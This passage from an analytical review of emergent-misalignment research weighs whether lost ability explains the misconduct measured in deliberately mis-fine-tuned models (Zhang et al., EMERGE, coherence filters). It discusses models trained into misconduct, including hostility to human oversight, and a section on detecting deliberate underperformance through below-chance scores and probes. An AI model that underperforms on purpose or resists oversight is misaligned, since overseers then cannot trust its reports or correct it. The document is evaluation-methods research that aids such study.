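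The amount of training may matter too. LoRA's unsafety scores levelled off at five examples per category, or 65 in all. The remaining 325 examples added little misconduct but may have increased the damage. Anyone building a model organism with LoRA should test the model's general abilities at several training-set sizes and stop when the misconduct is strong enough.

A result from the paper's re-alignment experiments also suggests that the training recipe contributes to the losses. Zhang and colleagues took the Llama model that IA3 had fine-tuned, which still scored 77.52, and used LoRA to train it on 500 examples meant to make it safer. Its score fell by 21.74 points to 55.78, two and a half times the drop when they used LoRA to train the original Llama on harmful answers. The researchers again attribute the drop to failures to follow instructions. The comparison is rough because the two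 datasets differ in more than their purpose, but it suggests that harmful content is not the main cause of Llama's losses.

Zhang and colleagues describe DPO's effectiveness in two ways, and neither fully matches their scores. They place DPO in a second tier with LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA, and give that tier a range of 48% to 59% unsafe replies. DPO averaged only 42% across the four models, so this description overstates its effect. Elsewhere they call DPO largely ineffective, however many examples they used. That understates its effect on two of the models, since DPO raised the share of unsafe replies by about 18 points for GLM-4 and 20 for Gemma, compared with 6 or 7 for Llama and Mistral.

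They also report that DPO did not harm ability when used to train models on harmful answers. In re-alignment, DPO was the most effective method but also lowered ability the most overall. The size of that loss is less clear, because the researchers call it slight in their list of findings and notable when they discuss Llama.

### When the score goes up

In 8 of the 24 combinations of model and method, the average ability score rose after fine-tuning for misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this fine-tuning may restore abilities that safety training had restricted. They compare this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that got worse after its developers removed explicit images from the training data.

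Their own figures give this idea little support. Much of the improvement comes from GSM8K, the test that probably had only 64 questions. Almost all of DPO's average gain of 1.03 points comes from a net ten more correct GSM8K answers across the four models, eight of them from Mistral. Without GSM8K, Mistral's gain of 1.97 points under DPO becomes a loss of 1.55, and two more of the eight gains become losses. The largest remaining gain is 1.36 points, for Gemma under DPO.

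If safety training had suppressed a model's knowledge, removing that training should raise scores on MMLU, the broadest of the four tests, but the largest gain in any combination is 0.60 points. Ability should also recover most where fine-tuning removed the most safety, but the reverse happened in Gemma. ORPO raised its unsafe replies to 80% and lowered its score by 1.39 points, while DPO raised unsafe replies to only 23% and the score rose by 2.19 points. Scores can also rise because a model follows the answer format better, as the Gemma 4 experiment showed. To test the suppression hypothesis directly, a researcher could check how often the starting model refuses or hedges on the benchmark questions and whether the gains occur on those questions.

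Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *The Poison of Alignment*, made a related claim three years earlier. They fine-tuned the raw 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a collection of chats, and then did so again after removing what they called aligned answers, in which the assistant declined to give the information that the user wanted. The second version scored higher on all four of their tests:

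| Test | Llama 2 before fine-tuning | With aligned answers | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

Bekbayev and colleagues describe the differences as 4% to 33%, but these are relative figures. The 33% is for HumanEval, where the model solved 20 problems instead of 15. The 3.7-point difference on MMLU is better evidence because that test is much larger.

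The experiment supports the view that refusals in the training data can make a chat model less able. It doesn't show that a finished model regains ability when trained to comply with harmful requests, because Bekbayev and colleagues never tried to undo safety training. Removing the aligned answers also shrank the dataset by about a third, so the two versions also differed in the amount and mix of their training. The researchers could have controlled for this by removing an equal number of other answers at random. The model fine-tuned without the aligned answers still did worse than raw Llama 2 on HumanEval and DROP, so refusals can't explain all of the ability lost in fine-tuning.

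### Repeated rounds

Many people can modify an open model in turn, and one person may undo another's safety training several times. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with Llama 3.1 and ORPO, alternating between training the model on the harmful answers and re-aligning it for five rounds. After each step they merged the trained matrices into the model's weights, so each new step built on all the earlier changes.

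Ability declined modestly over the five rounds with each of three re-alignment datasets, though the researchers plot the decline without giving the scores. In the two additional experiments, the scores after each session of harmful training fell steadily, while those after re-alignment only fluctuated. A single round of the same harmful training had raised Llama's average by 0.72 points, so testing only before and after one round would not have predicted the later losses.

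When Zhang and colleagues used their main re-alignment dataset, they also found that training on harmful answers produced fewer unsafe replies in each successive round, while more unsafe replies remained after each re-alignment. Even re-aligning the model on the original 390 questions, with the refusals now as the preferred answers, did not return it to its earlier state. A re-aligned model organism is therefore a poor substitute for the starting model in a capability regression test, and the experimenter needs to keep an untouched copy of the starting model.

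## EMERGE: 104 fine-tuned models and three ability tests

Zhang and colleagues varied the fine-tuning method and used the same harmful examples throughout. Domingues and colleagues instead used a single LoRA recipe when they built EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen sets of bad examples, which produced 104 fine-tuned models. EMERGE mainly measures misconduct, but the researchers also ran three ability tests before and after fine-tuning to find out how much of the apparent misconduct might be due to lost ability.

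### One recipe for every model

The researchers chose half of the models by a rule they had set in advance. From each of the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, they took the newest open instruction-tuned model with 4 to 70 billion parameters, as of September 2026. They considered only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. They then added four older Qwen and Gemma models to widen the range of sizes.

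Six of the thirteen datasets come from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and cover cars, careers, education, personal finance, law and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions on each subject and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Domingues and colleagues trained on the obviously wrong answers because they expected these to cause the most misalignment, although the subtly wrong ones had caused slightly more in the earlier paper. Another six datasets, from a 2025 study by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, contain malicious replies, bad medical answers, wrong maths, slanted political opinions, flattery of the user's views and invented facts. The last dataset is computer code with security holes.

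EMERGE trained every model once on each dataset, in a single pass through the examples, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times higher for LoRA, but the two rates are not directly comparable because EMERGE multiplies the trained matrices by 64/√32, or about 11.3, instead of the conventional 64/32, or 2. Each update to those matrices therefore has a larger effect on the model.

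To measure misconduct, the researchers wrote no new prompts but collected 3,202 from existing benchmarks, about 400 for each of eight behaviours. They dropped any prompt on the subject of a model's training data, sampled ten answers to each of the rest, and had two judge models rate the answers. If r is the share of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards, the shift in a behaviour is

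(r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5, because the model now misbehaves on half of the answers that used to be acceptable. A model's susceptibility is its average shift over the behaviours and datasets.

### The three tests and the five-point flag

ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and IFEval need no judge model. If a judge scored ability as well as misconduct, it could misread clumsy answers and so lower a model's ability score while raising its misconduct score, making the two look related when they were not. Together, the tests also cover the main skills that the misconduct prompts require.

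Domingues and colleagues used 500 questions from ARC, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. They calculated capability change as the unweighted average of the three changes in score, so each GSM8K or IFEval question counts 2.5 times as much as an ARC question.

These samples are small. If fine-tuning changes the result on a fifth of the questions, the paired formula gives a standard error for one fine-tuned model of about 2.0 points on ARC, 3.2 on each of the other two tests and 1.6 on the average of the three. A 95% interval for the average would then extend about three points to either side. The paper doesn't report the true share of changed results, which could be higher or lower. The researchers write that they give bootstrap intervals for the capability changes, but the paper doesn't include any.

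EMERGE strictly excludes tests on the training subject. In the dataset of invented facts, 1,143 of the 4,992 examples concern science and 54 concern maths. That is enough to exclude both ARC and GSM8K, so the capability change for this dataset is measured on only 200 IFEval requests.

With the exclusions, the average capability change is −1.36 points. It would be about −2.0 if all three tests counted for every dataset. Nearly all of the difference comes from the large drop in GSM8K scores after training on wrong maths.

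The researchers flag a result as possibly confounded if the capability change is worse than −5 points and misalignment has also risen. "Confounded" means that lost ability could be producing some of the measured misconduct. Because the capability change is an average, the flag can miss a large loss on one test. A model that lost 14 points on ARC and nothing on the other two tests would not be flagged, because its average change would be −4.7. The flag is also more sensitive to chance when the researchers exclude a test. For the dataset of invented facts, an unlucky sample of IFEval requests could trigger it.

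### Two models account for the average loss

The table shows each model's average over the thirteen datasets.

| Model | Susceptibility | Capability change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
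| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Only Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B lost more than five points. The other six models stayed within 1.7 points of their starting scores and gained 0.3 on average, so these two account for all of the average loss. Their losses are about four times the standard error for a single fine-tuned model, so they probably didn't result from an unlucky choice of questions. The changes in the other models are small enough to be noise.

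Size does not explain the pattern. Gemma-3-4B is the smallest of the eight models, but Ministral is larger than Qwen3-8B, whose score rose slightly. The same learning rate may change some models more than others, which would fit with Ministral changing the most in both behavior and ability. Domingues and colleagues could not test this idea because they tried only one training recipe.

The two newest models provide little evidence about whether training a model to misbehave reduces its abilities. Qwen3.8-27B kept its test scores, but its behavior also stayed the same. The researchers suggest that its design made LoRA less effective. Only 16 of its 64 layers use the standard attention mechanism, and LoRA did not alter the components that do the equivalent job in the other 48. Gemma-4-31B's behavior changed only slightly more. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B provide better evidence because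 they all became clearly more misaligned without any average loss on the tests.

Ministral has the highest susceptibility and the largest loss of ability, so Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its misalignment score may reflect that loss. For four of the eight behaviours, judges grade answers against a reference, so they can mistake errors caused by lost knowledge for misconduct. Ministral's average shift on these four is 0.63.

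Lost ability is a less likely explanation for shifts on the other four behaviours, which are dangerous content, abuse, hostility to human oversight, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model counts as aligned on these if it refuses or gives a safe answer. Losing knowledge should not make a model more willing to write insults, and it should make its instructions for a weapon less useful. A damaged model might still fail to recognise a harmful request, so lost ability can't be ruled out. Ministral's average shift on these four is 0.48, compared with 0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B, and Ministral had the largest shift of any model on all eight behaviours. It therefore appears to have shifted the most, though lost ability may have somewhat exaggerated its lead.

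Gemma-3-4B is evidence that lost ability doesn't fully explain the misalignment scores. It lost almost as much ability as Ministral, but its susceptibility is less than half of Ministral's and nearly the same as that of Gemma-3-12B, which lost none. If lost ability were producing the misalignment scores, the smaller Gemma should have scored well above the larger one. Llama-3.3-70B had the second-highest susceptibility but lost only 1.7 points. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between susceptibility and lost ability is weak, at about 0.26, though eight models are too few to measure it well.

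### What the averages hide

The results for each dataset are averages over the eight models. Parentheses mark tests that the researchers excluded because the training data covered their subject. The last column averages the remaining tests, using the rounded figures.

| Training data | ARC | GSM8K | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong legal advice | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 | −5.5 |
| Wrong science | (−1.9) | −3.7 | −3.6 | −3.7 |
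| Wrong financial advice | −4.1 | −4.6 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Malicious replies | (−4.1) | −6.1 | +0.4 | −2.9 |
| Wrong advice on education | −0.4 | −2.8 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Insecure code | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Wrong career advice | −0.5 | −3.1 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Bad medical answers | −4.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong advice on cars | −0.2 | −3.6 | +1.8 | −0.7 |
| Slanted political opinions | −0.2 | +1.1 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
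| Wrong maths | −0.3 | (−22.6) | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Invented facts | (−0.2) | (+1.5) | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Flattery | (−0.3) | +1.9 | +1.8 | +1.9 |

Training on wrong legal advice did the most damage, with an average change of −5.5, but the effect varied widely between tests. ARC scores fell by nearly twice that much, while IFEval scores hardly moved. A researcher who ran only IFEval would have concluded that the training was harmless.

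The figure of −10.6 is an average of eight changes that add up to about −85 points, so individual models could have lost much more. Each model might have lost 10 or 11 points, or two might have lost more than 40 each while the other six stayed the same. An uneven split seems more likely, because Ministral and Gemma-3-4B account for the overall loss. Domingues and colleagues report averages by model and by dataset but not the 104 separate results, so readers can't tell which of the legal models kept their abilities.

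It is also unclear why fine-tuning on legal advice does so much more harm than fine-tuning on education or career advice, which lowers ARC scores by half a point or less. All three datasets have the same number of questions and come from the same procedure. Badly formatted answers can't be the reason, because the researchers score ARC by the probability the model gives each option.

GSM8K scores seem to depend on the source of the data as well as its subject. All six datasets from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* lowered the scores, by 3.9 points on average. Of the six from Chen and colleagues, the medical answers, political opinions, flattery and invented facts raised them by 1.1 to 1.9 points. It would be odd if wrong advice about cars harmed a model's arithmetic while bad medical answers helped it. Style may explain the difference, because datasets from one source tend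 to share a style, and style can affect a test that requires written working, as Shi and colleagues found when their models learned to write short answers. The average length of each model's GSM8K solutions would show whether these models also learned to write shorter answers.

Chance may contribute to this pattern. If all eight models answered the same 200 maths questions, an unlucky choice of questions could affect them all in the same way, and averaging over models would not remove the error. Each model also has only one starting score, which is used in all thirteen of its comparisons. The smaller GSM8K changes are therefore not independent pieces of evidence for damage. The falls of 10.6 points on ARC and 22.6 on GSM8K are too large for chance to explain.

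### Could lost ability explain the misconduct?

Domingues and colleagues examined this possibility for the four behaviours that judges grade against a reference answer:

- Hallucination means contradicting a known fact.
- Sycophancy means giving in to a user's mistaken claim or tailoring an answer to the user's politics.
- Deception means denying, under pressure, a fact that the model has been told is true.
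- Discrimination means picking out a person by stereotype when the scenario doesn't say who is responsible.

The researchers checked whether the fine-tuned models that lost more ability also shifted more. They then compared each model with a control fine-tuned on good answers with the same training settings. The controls also used the same prompts for twelve of the thirteen datasets, but the insecure-code control used mostly different ones.

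| Behaviour | Correlation with capability change | Shift after bad answers | Shift after good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.27 | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Sycophancy | −0.07 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Deception | −0.16 | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Discrimination | −0.04 | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Average of the four | – | 0.261 | −0.023 |

The correlations are negative, meaning that models that lost more ability tended to misbehave more, as we would expect if lost ability caused the misconduct. But the correlations are weak. The −0.27 for hallucination corresponds to about 7% of the variation, and the figure for discrimination is close to zero. Noise in the ability scores will have weakened the correlations, but probably not by much, because the differences between models are large compared with the likely sampling error.

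The comparison with the controls is more persuasive. Models trained on bad answers shifted by 0.261 on average over the four behaviours, while the controls moved very slightly in the other direction. Capability fell by 1.36 points in the models trained on bad answers and rose by 0.14 points in the controls, a difference of 1.50. The researchers argue that this difference is too small to account for such a large difference in behaviour.

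The raw rates support them. Averaged over the eight models, the share of hallucinated answers rose by about 19 percentage points, while ability fell by 1.36. In Ministral, hallucination rose by about 50 points from a starting rate of 30.5%. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for that rise, because the model would have to have lost most of the everyday facts it knew while losing less than seven points on tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions. Gemma-3-4B is less clear. Its hallucination rate rose by only 15 points and its ability fell by 5.85, so lost ability could explain a larger share of the rise.

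In the controls, training on good answers with this recipe had almost no effect on average ability, so the 1.5-point gap must come from the bad answers and not from fine-tuning itself. The harmful content of those answers may not be the cause, because bad answers may also be shorter or less careful than good ones, and a model that learned either habit could score lower.

The results make it very unlikely that broad damage from fine-tuning produced most of the misconduct. They are weaker evidence against a narrow loss of knowledge. The hallucination prompts mainly concern history, films, books and similar subjects, which none of the three ability tests covers. A model could lose such facts and still do well on school science. The controls don't rule this out, because training on false answers might overwrite facts in a way that training on true answers would not. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge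 that their capability measurements cannot fully exclude lost knowledge as an explanation.

The correlations also don't establish the direction of causation. A fine-tuned model might hallucinate because it has forgotten facts, but it might also have picked up a general habit of giving wrong answers, which would both raise its hallucination rate and lower its ARC score. In that case the misconduct would cause the capability loss, and correcting the misalignment score for that loss would remove some of the behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure.

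### One training run for each pair

The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset once, with one random seed. Another seed would change the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices, so the resulting model might lose more or less ability. The researchers' confidence intervals for susceptibility don't include this variation, because they resample only the prompts. For example, Ministral's susceptibility of 0.565 has an interval of 0.560 to 0.569. That is a very precise estimate for these thirteen fine-tuned models, but it is little help in predicting what thirteen new ones would do.

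This problem is less serious for the averages. Ministral's loss of 6.67 points comes from thirteen runs, so chance would have to lower scores consistently across them to produce it. The result for legal advice comes from eight runs, one per model, and one or two failed runs could have had a large effect on it. Repeating the legal fine-tune with three or four seeds on Ministral and Gemma-3-4B would test this and take little compute.

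The controls do not remove the uncertainty due to random seeds. Domingues and colleagues say in one place that each control used the same seed as its paired model, and in another that the seeds differed. Even with a shared seed, training on different answers makes the two models diverge, so a new seed could widen or narrow the gap between them. With about a hundred pairs, the average gap in behaviour is robust to this variation, but the 1.5-point gap in ability is small enough that repeated runs could change it noticeably.

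### Lost ability and learned wrong answers

A model's scores can fall because it has lost an ability, or because it has learned to give wrong answers even though it may still be able to give the right ones. Domingues and colleagues do not try to separate these two causes, so the argument here is an analysis of their results and not one of their findings.

Suppose a model takes a test with four options per question. It knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the others, so its expected score is

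k + (1 − k)/4.

If it scores 85% before fine-tuning, it knows the answers to 80% of the questions and gets another 5% by guessing. Its score then falls to 75%. If the model has lost knowledge, it now knows only about 67% of the answers. But suppose it still knows 80% and deliberately misses a share w of them. Its expected score is then

k(1 − w) + (1 − k)/4,

and a score of 75% means that w is 12.5%. In other words, a model that has forgotten a sixth of what it knew gets the same score as one that has forgotten nothing but gives a wrong answer to one in eight of the questions it could get right.

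A score below chance would help to separate the two. A model that guesses at random should score about 25%. One that scores clearly lower must be avoiding the right answers, which it can't do reliably unless something in it can identify them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows this reasoning from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to detect patients who fake memory loss.

The method works only in extreme cases, because by the formula above, the score drops below 25% only when w is greater than 75%, however much the model knows. In the example, a model that deliberately missed half of the answers it knew would score 45%, but a model that had forgotten a great deal could get the same score. So a score above chance is not evidence that a model is doing its best.

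Even when Cacioli instructed three small models to underperform on ten-option questions, none of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing. Llama 3 gave many more wrong answers, but mostly by choosing the fifth or sixth option regardless of the question. When told to pick the least likely answer, two of the three models scored as low as 2% or 3%, so they could avoid right answers when given a specific instruction. Favouring certain answer positions is therefore a third possible cause of a lower multiple-choice score, besides forgetting and deliberate avoidance.

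The distinction matters most for the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on wrong maths, whose GSM8K scores fell by an average of 22.6 points. GSM8K answers are numbers, and a random number is almost never right, so chance is close to zero and scores can't fall meaningfully below it. Suppose a model's score fell from 90% to 67.4%. The model might have lost the ability to solve a quarter of the problems it used to get right, or it might still be able to solve them all but have learned to put errors in a quarter of its solutions.

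The second explanation seems more likely. The training examples were wrong solutions to maths problems, so a model that imitates them will make mistakes because it was trained to. General damage would also have lowered the ARC and IFEval scores, which barely changed. But this evidence is indirect, since neither test requires much arithmetic.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct check on different models. They sorted wrong solutions to GSM8K problems into five levels, from careless slips to nonsense, and used LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level. The fine-tuned models' solutions to new problems were about as wrong as the ones they had learned from.

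The researchers then turned the new problems into multiple-choice questions. Each had six options, the true answer and one wrong answer from each level. They rotated the letters so that a preference for one position could not affect the result. The models still gave the true answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, so they could recognise right answers that they did not write when asked to solve the same problems.

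This is good evidence that a model can give wrong answers after such training without having lost ability, but it has two limits. First, recognising the right number among six is easier than working it out, particularly when some of the alternatives are absurd, so a model could pass this test after losing some skill at multi-step arithmetic. Second, the training changed the model's internal activity even though it didn't change which option the model chose. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The more extreme the errors in the training data, the less the probe could distinguish the model's newly learned kind of wrong answer from the truth.

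Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly preserved general ability. MMLU and IFEval scores changed little after training on wrong maths, but their trivia dataset lowered MMLU scores and their cooking dataset lowered IFEval scores. As the training data became more wrong, misaligned answers rose from 4% to more than 60%, but the losses in ability did not grow. In a second experiment, they trained models to assert a single false fact, such as that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union. For the two facts on which they ran ability tests, MMLU stayed within about a point of the starting score, but IFEval was five to eight points lower than for a control that learned the true fact. This supports Domingues and colleagues' decision to include an instruction-following test.

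An experimenter could run the same multiple-choice check on EMERGE's maths models. For each GSM8K problem that a model solved before fine-tuning and failed afterwards, the model would choose between the true answer and its own wrong one. If it usually chose the true answer, that would suggest a learned habit rather than a lost ability. The experimenter could also give the model a few correct solutions, in the prompt or as further training, and see whether its score recovers. A few examples can't teach a model arithmetic, so a quick recovery would mean that the model had kept the ability. A failure to recover would be harder to interpret, because a strong habit might also prevent recovery.

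The 10.6-point fall on ARC after fine-tuning on wrong legal advice needs the same check, because the exclusion rule does not cover it. The researchers count the fall as a change in general ability because law and school science are different subjects. But emergent misalignment spreads across subjects, so a model that has learned to give wrong legal answers might also choose wrong science answers. ARC questions usually have four options, so a model can score below chance here. If any of the eight legal models scored well under 25%, with its choices spread evenly over the option letters, it would still have the knowledge its score suggests it has lost.

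## Coherence scores used in place of ability tests

Many studies of emergent misalignment include no ability tests like those in EMERGE. Often their only check on the quality of a fine-tuned model's answers is the coherence score, which the judge model assigns along with a score from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. An answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The first study of emergent misalignment introduced this rule, and Domingues and colleagues report that most later studies have kept that study's approach to scoring.

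In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) applied the rule to three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Saxena fine-tuned them on harmful medical advice, with a formatting instruction at the end of every training question, then asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as world leader. GPT-4o judged 50 answers to each question. It counted 12.2% to 22.8% of answers as misaligned when the prompt included the formatting instruction, and at most 1.0% when it didn't.

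The score is usually not the single number that the judge writes, but an average over the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ t × p(t) / Σ p(t),

where t runs over the possible scores and p(t) is the probability the judge gives to each. If the judge gives 20 a probability of 0.4 and 30 a probability of 0.6, the score is 26.

### What the filter removes

Fine-tuning can make a model produce broken text, and a low alignment score for unrelated fragments is weak evidence of misconduct. The coherence threshold filters out such text, so a model that produces only gibberish can't be counted as misaligned.

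This protection takes little extra work because the researcher already has the answers and needs only one more rating for each, whereas an ability test needs new questions and new answers from both models. The filter also checks the same answers that determine the misalignment rate. A model could do well on school science and still ramble when asked for advice, which only a check on the advice would reveal.

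The threshold is low, however. Under the usual instructions, an answer that partly makes sense but seems confused or rambling scores 50, so an answer slightly better passes. A model's average coherence could fall from 95 to 60 without any answer failing the filter.

Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, give an example of a reply that can pass a coherence threshold. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, on harmless fiction and then asked it whether a beginner could safely try scuba diving alone. The reply was many paragraphs long and compared a breathing regulator to a combustion engine joined to a tank of air. The judge counted it as misaligned. The judge also rated it above 50 for coherence if Hao and Andrews applied the usual threshold, as their description of the procedure implies.

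### Fluent answers can be wrong

The judge that rates coherence has no answer key, by design. Gupta and colleagues told the judge in their coherence prompt to ignore whether an answer is correct, and added that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100. But the same prompt describes an answer that scores 100 as having no hallucinations, so the instructions conflict if the judge detects a fluent falsehood. The example prompts for EMERGE don't mention hallucinations.

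Hao and Andrews also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on customer-support conversations. When a user asked this model whether it was safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, it confidently said yes, because the circuit would be incomplete. The answer is clear and on topic, but it is false and dangerous. The judge counted it as misaligned, but Hao and Andrews attribute it to a lack of knowledge about outlets.

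They may be right, but one answer can't establish the cause. The fine-tuned model may have forgotten the fact, the starting model may never have known it, or training on eager customer-service replies may have made the model more likely to agree with users. Asking the starting model the same question twenty times would help distinguish these explanations. The coherence score can't distinguish them because the answer would be fluent in all three cases.

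Answering the questions takes little ability. In one of the eight that Saxena used, the user just says they are bored. A model could lose much of its ability in arithmetic and chemistry and still give a coherent reply, such as suggesting a walk. A high coherence score on such questions could therefore hide a loss of ability, as a high score on a saturated benchmark could.

Even as a measure of fluency, the coherence score has to be compared with the starting model's. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data and found that 76.5% of its answers (918 of 1,200) were coherent. They don't report the figure for the original model on the same questions. A drop from 98% would mean that fine-tuning did a lot of damage to the model's writing, while a drop from 80% would mean it did very little.

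### Coherence and ability in EMERGE

EMERGE does make this comparison and also reports ability scores for the same models. The table shows the changes in the share of coherent answers and in capability, each averaged over the thirteen training datasets.

| Model | Change in coherent answers (points) | Capability change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | −23.0 | −6.67 |
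| Gemma-3-4B | −16.7 | −5.85 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence of any model, but its ability score rose by a point. The two Gemma 3 models' coherence losses differed by only 2.5 points, but one model lost nearly six points of ability and the other gained slightly. A researcher with only the coherence scores could not have told which one had lost ability.

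Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two columns is zero and the ordinary correlation is about 0.36, though eight models are too few to estimate either one well. EMERGE therefore shows that coherence is a poor guide to ability, but its averages include no example of the most worrying case, in which a model loses a lot of ability while its coherence holds steady. Both models that lost more than five points of ability also lost a good deal of coherence.

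The difference may arise partly because ARC and GSM8K don't score writing quality, and a rambling answer can still meet many of IFEval's conditions. The misconduct prompts allow answers of up to 600 tokens, each chosen with some randomness, so an unstable model has many chances to drift off topic. Qwen3-8B's loss of coherence is real, but the three ability tests didn't detect it, so the two kinds of measurement are most useful together.

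Judge errors could account for some of the measured drop in coherence. In 132 of EMERGE's prompts, the user only asks whether the model is sure of an earlier answer. Given only that message, the judge tended to label short but reasonable replies as incoherent, and Domingues and colleagues fixed this by including the earlier conversation. A fine-tuned model that has learned to answer briefly might similarly lose points on other prompts. The researchers report how well their judges agreed with a human about misalignment and refusals, but not about coherence.

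They conclude that lost coherence is a side effect of fine-tuning, not a sign of how susceptible a model is to emergent misalignment. The Qwen3-8B results support this, since that model's misconduct rose only moderately.

### Coherent answers or all answers

Once the filter has removed some answers, the researcher has to decide what to divide by. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are coherent, and 12 of those are misaligned. The misalignment rate is 12/60, or 20%, of the coherent answers, but only 12/100, or 12%, of all answers. In general, if c is the share of answers that are coherent and m is the misaligned share of those, the rate among all answers is

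c × m.

Both figures are legitimate. The 20% is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned, and the 12% is the share of all answers that are both coherent and misaligned. Comparing a figure of one kind with a figure of the other is misleading.

Studies with the same thresholds use different denominators to calculate misalignment rates. Gupta and colleagues divide by the number of coherent answers. They found 54 misaligned answers among 918 coherent ones, a rate of 5.88%, but dividing by all 1,200 answers would give 4.50%. Saxena doesn't specify the denominator, but every rate in the paper matches a whole number of answers out of 400, to within rounding. The simplest explanation is that Saxena divided by all the answers, since the number of coherent ones would vary between conditions, but it is also possible that nearly every answer was coherent.

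EMERGE calculates the rate of each behaviour over coherent answers. For the four behaviours that judges grade against a reference answer, it also excludes refusals, because a refusal to answer a factual question leaves nothing to compare with the reference. It keeps refusals in the denominator for the other four behaviours. Fine-tuning can therefore change a hallucination rate by changing which questions the model answers.

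### When models lose different amounts of coherence

Dividing the number of harmful answers by the number of coherent ones gives a fair comparison between two models only if the answers the filter removes would have been harmful about as often as those it keeps. Suppose two models would each give 20 harmful answers out of 100 if all their answers made sense. After fine-tuning, model A gives 10 incoherent answers and model B gives 40. Each model's rate of harmful answers among the coherent ones then depends on which of its answers were incoherent.

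| Answers that become incoherent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 18/90 = 20.0% | 12/60 = 20.0% |
| Only harmless ones | 20/90 = 22.2% | 20/60 = 33.3% |
| Harmful ones first | 10/90 = 11.1% | 0/60 = 0% |

B appears 1.5 times as misaligned as A in the second row and perfectly safe in the third, though the underlying tendency is the same throughout. Dividing by all answers would correct the second row, making both rates 20%, but would introduce an error in the first, making them 18% and 12%.

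We can't tell from the surviving answers which row applies, but the counts limit the possible underlying rate. In the earlier example with 60 coherent answers, anywhere from none to all of the 40 answers that the filter removed could have been harmful, so the underlying rate lies between 12% and 52%. For Gupta and colleagues' model, the same calculation gives a range from 4.5% to 28.0%. These limits are extreme, and for real gibberish it may be meaningless to ask what the model would otherwise have said, but they show how much a result could depend on the discarded answers.

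The problem affects a comparison between two models in EMERGE. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B expressed hostility to human oversight in 23.5% of its coherent answers and Qwen3-32B in 24.4%, but the smaller model lost about twice as much coherence. If 95% of each model's answers were coherent before fine-tuning, the rates among all answers would be roughly 16% for Qwen3-8B and 20% for Qwen3-32B. These estimates are rough because the 95% figure is an assumption and the losses of coherence are averages over all eight behaviours.

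Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that where coherence drops substantially, the remaining answers may be a skewed sample. To check for one form of this problem, they recalculated every shift using only the prompts that had scored answers from both the starting model and the fine-tuned model. The new results correlated with the originals at 1.00, so comparing slightly different sets of prompts did not produce their findings. This check can't recover the answers that the filter removed. If a fine-tuned model became incoherent on the prompts where it would have been most harmful, those prompts would be missing from both calculations.

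Saxena's experiment did not test whether the models became less coherent without the formatting instruction. A misalignment rate near zero could mean that the answers were harmless or that the harmful ones failed the coherence threshold. The second explanation is unlikely, because nearly every harmful answer would have had to become unintelligible without the instruction. But readers can't check this, because the paper's main text gives neither the share of coherent answers nor any ability scores. One small table of the total, coherent and misaligned counts for each condition would let readers calculate either rate and the limits on it.

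### The same answers under different judges

The choice of judge and the exact form of the threshold also affect the result. Gupta and colleagues measured this by scoring the same answers several times. Two sets of answers came from Llama 3.1 models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data, one on 5,000 examples of unpopular taste in subjects such as art and music, and the other on 200 factual answers with a scatological theme. A third set came from a model that Kaczér and colleagues had fine-tuned on legal data in an earlier study.

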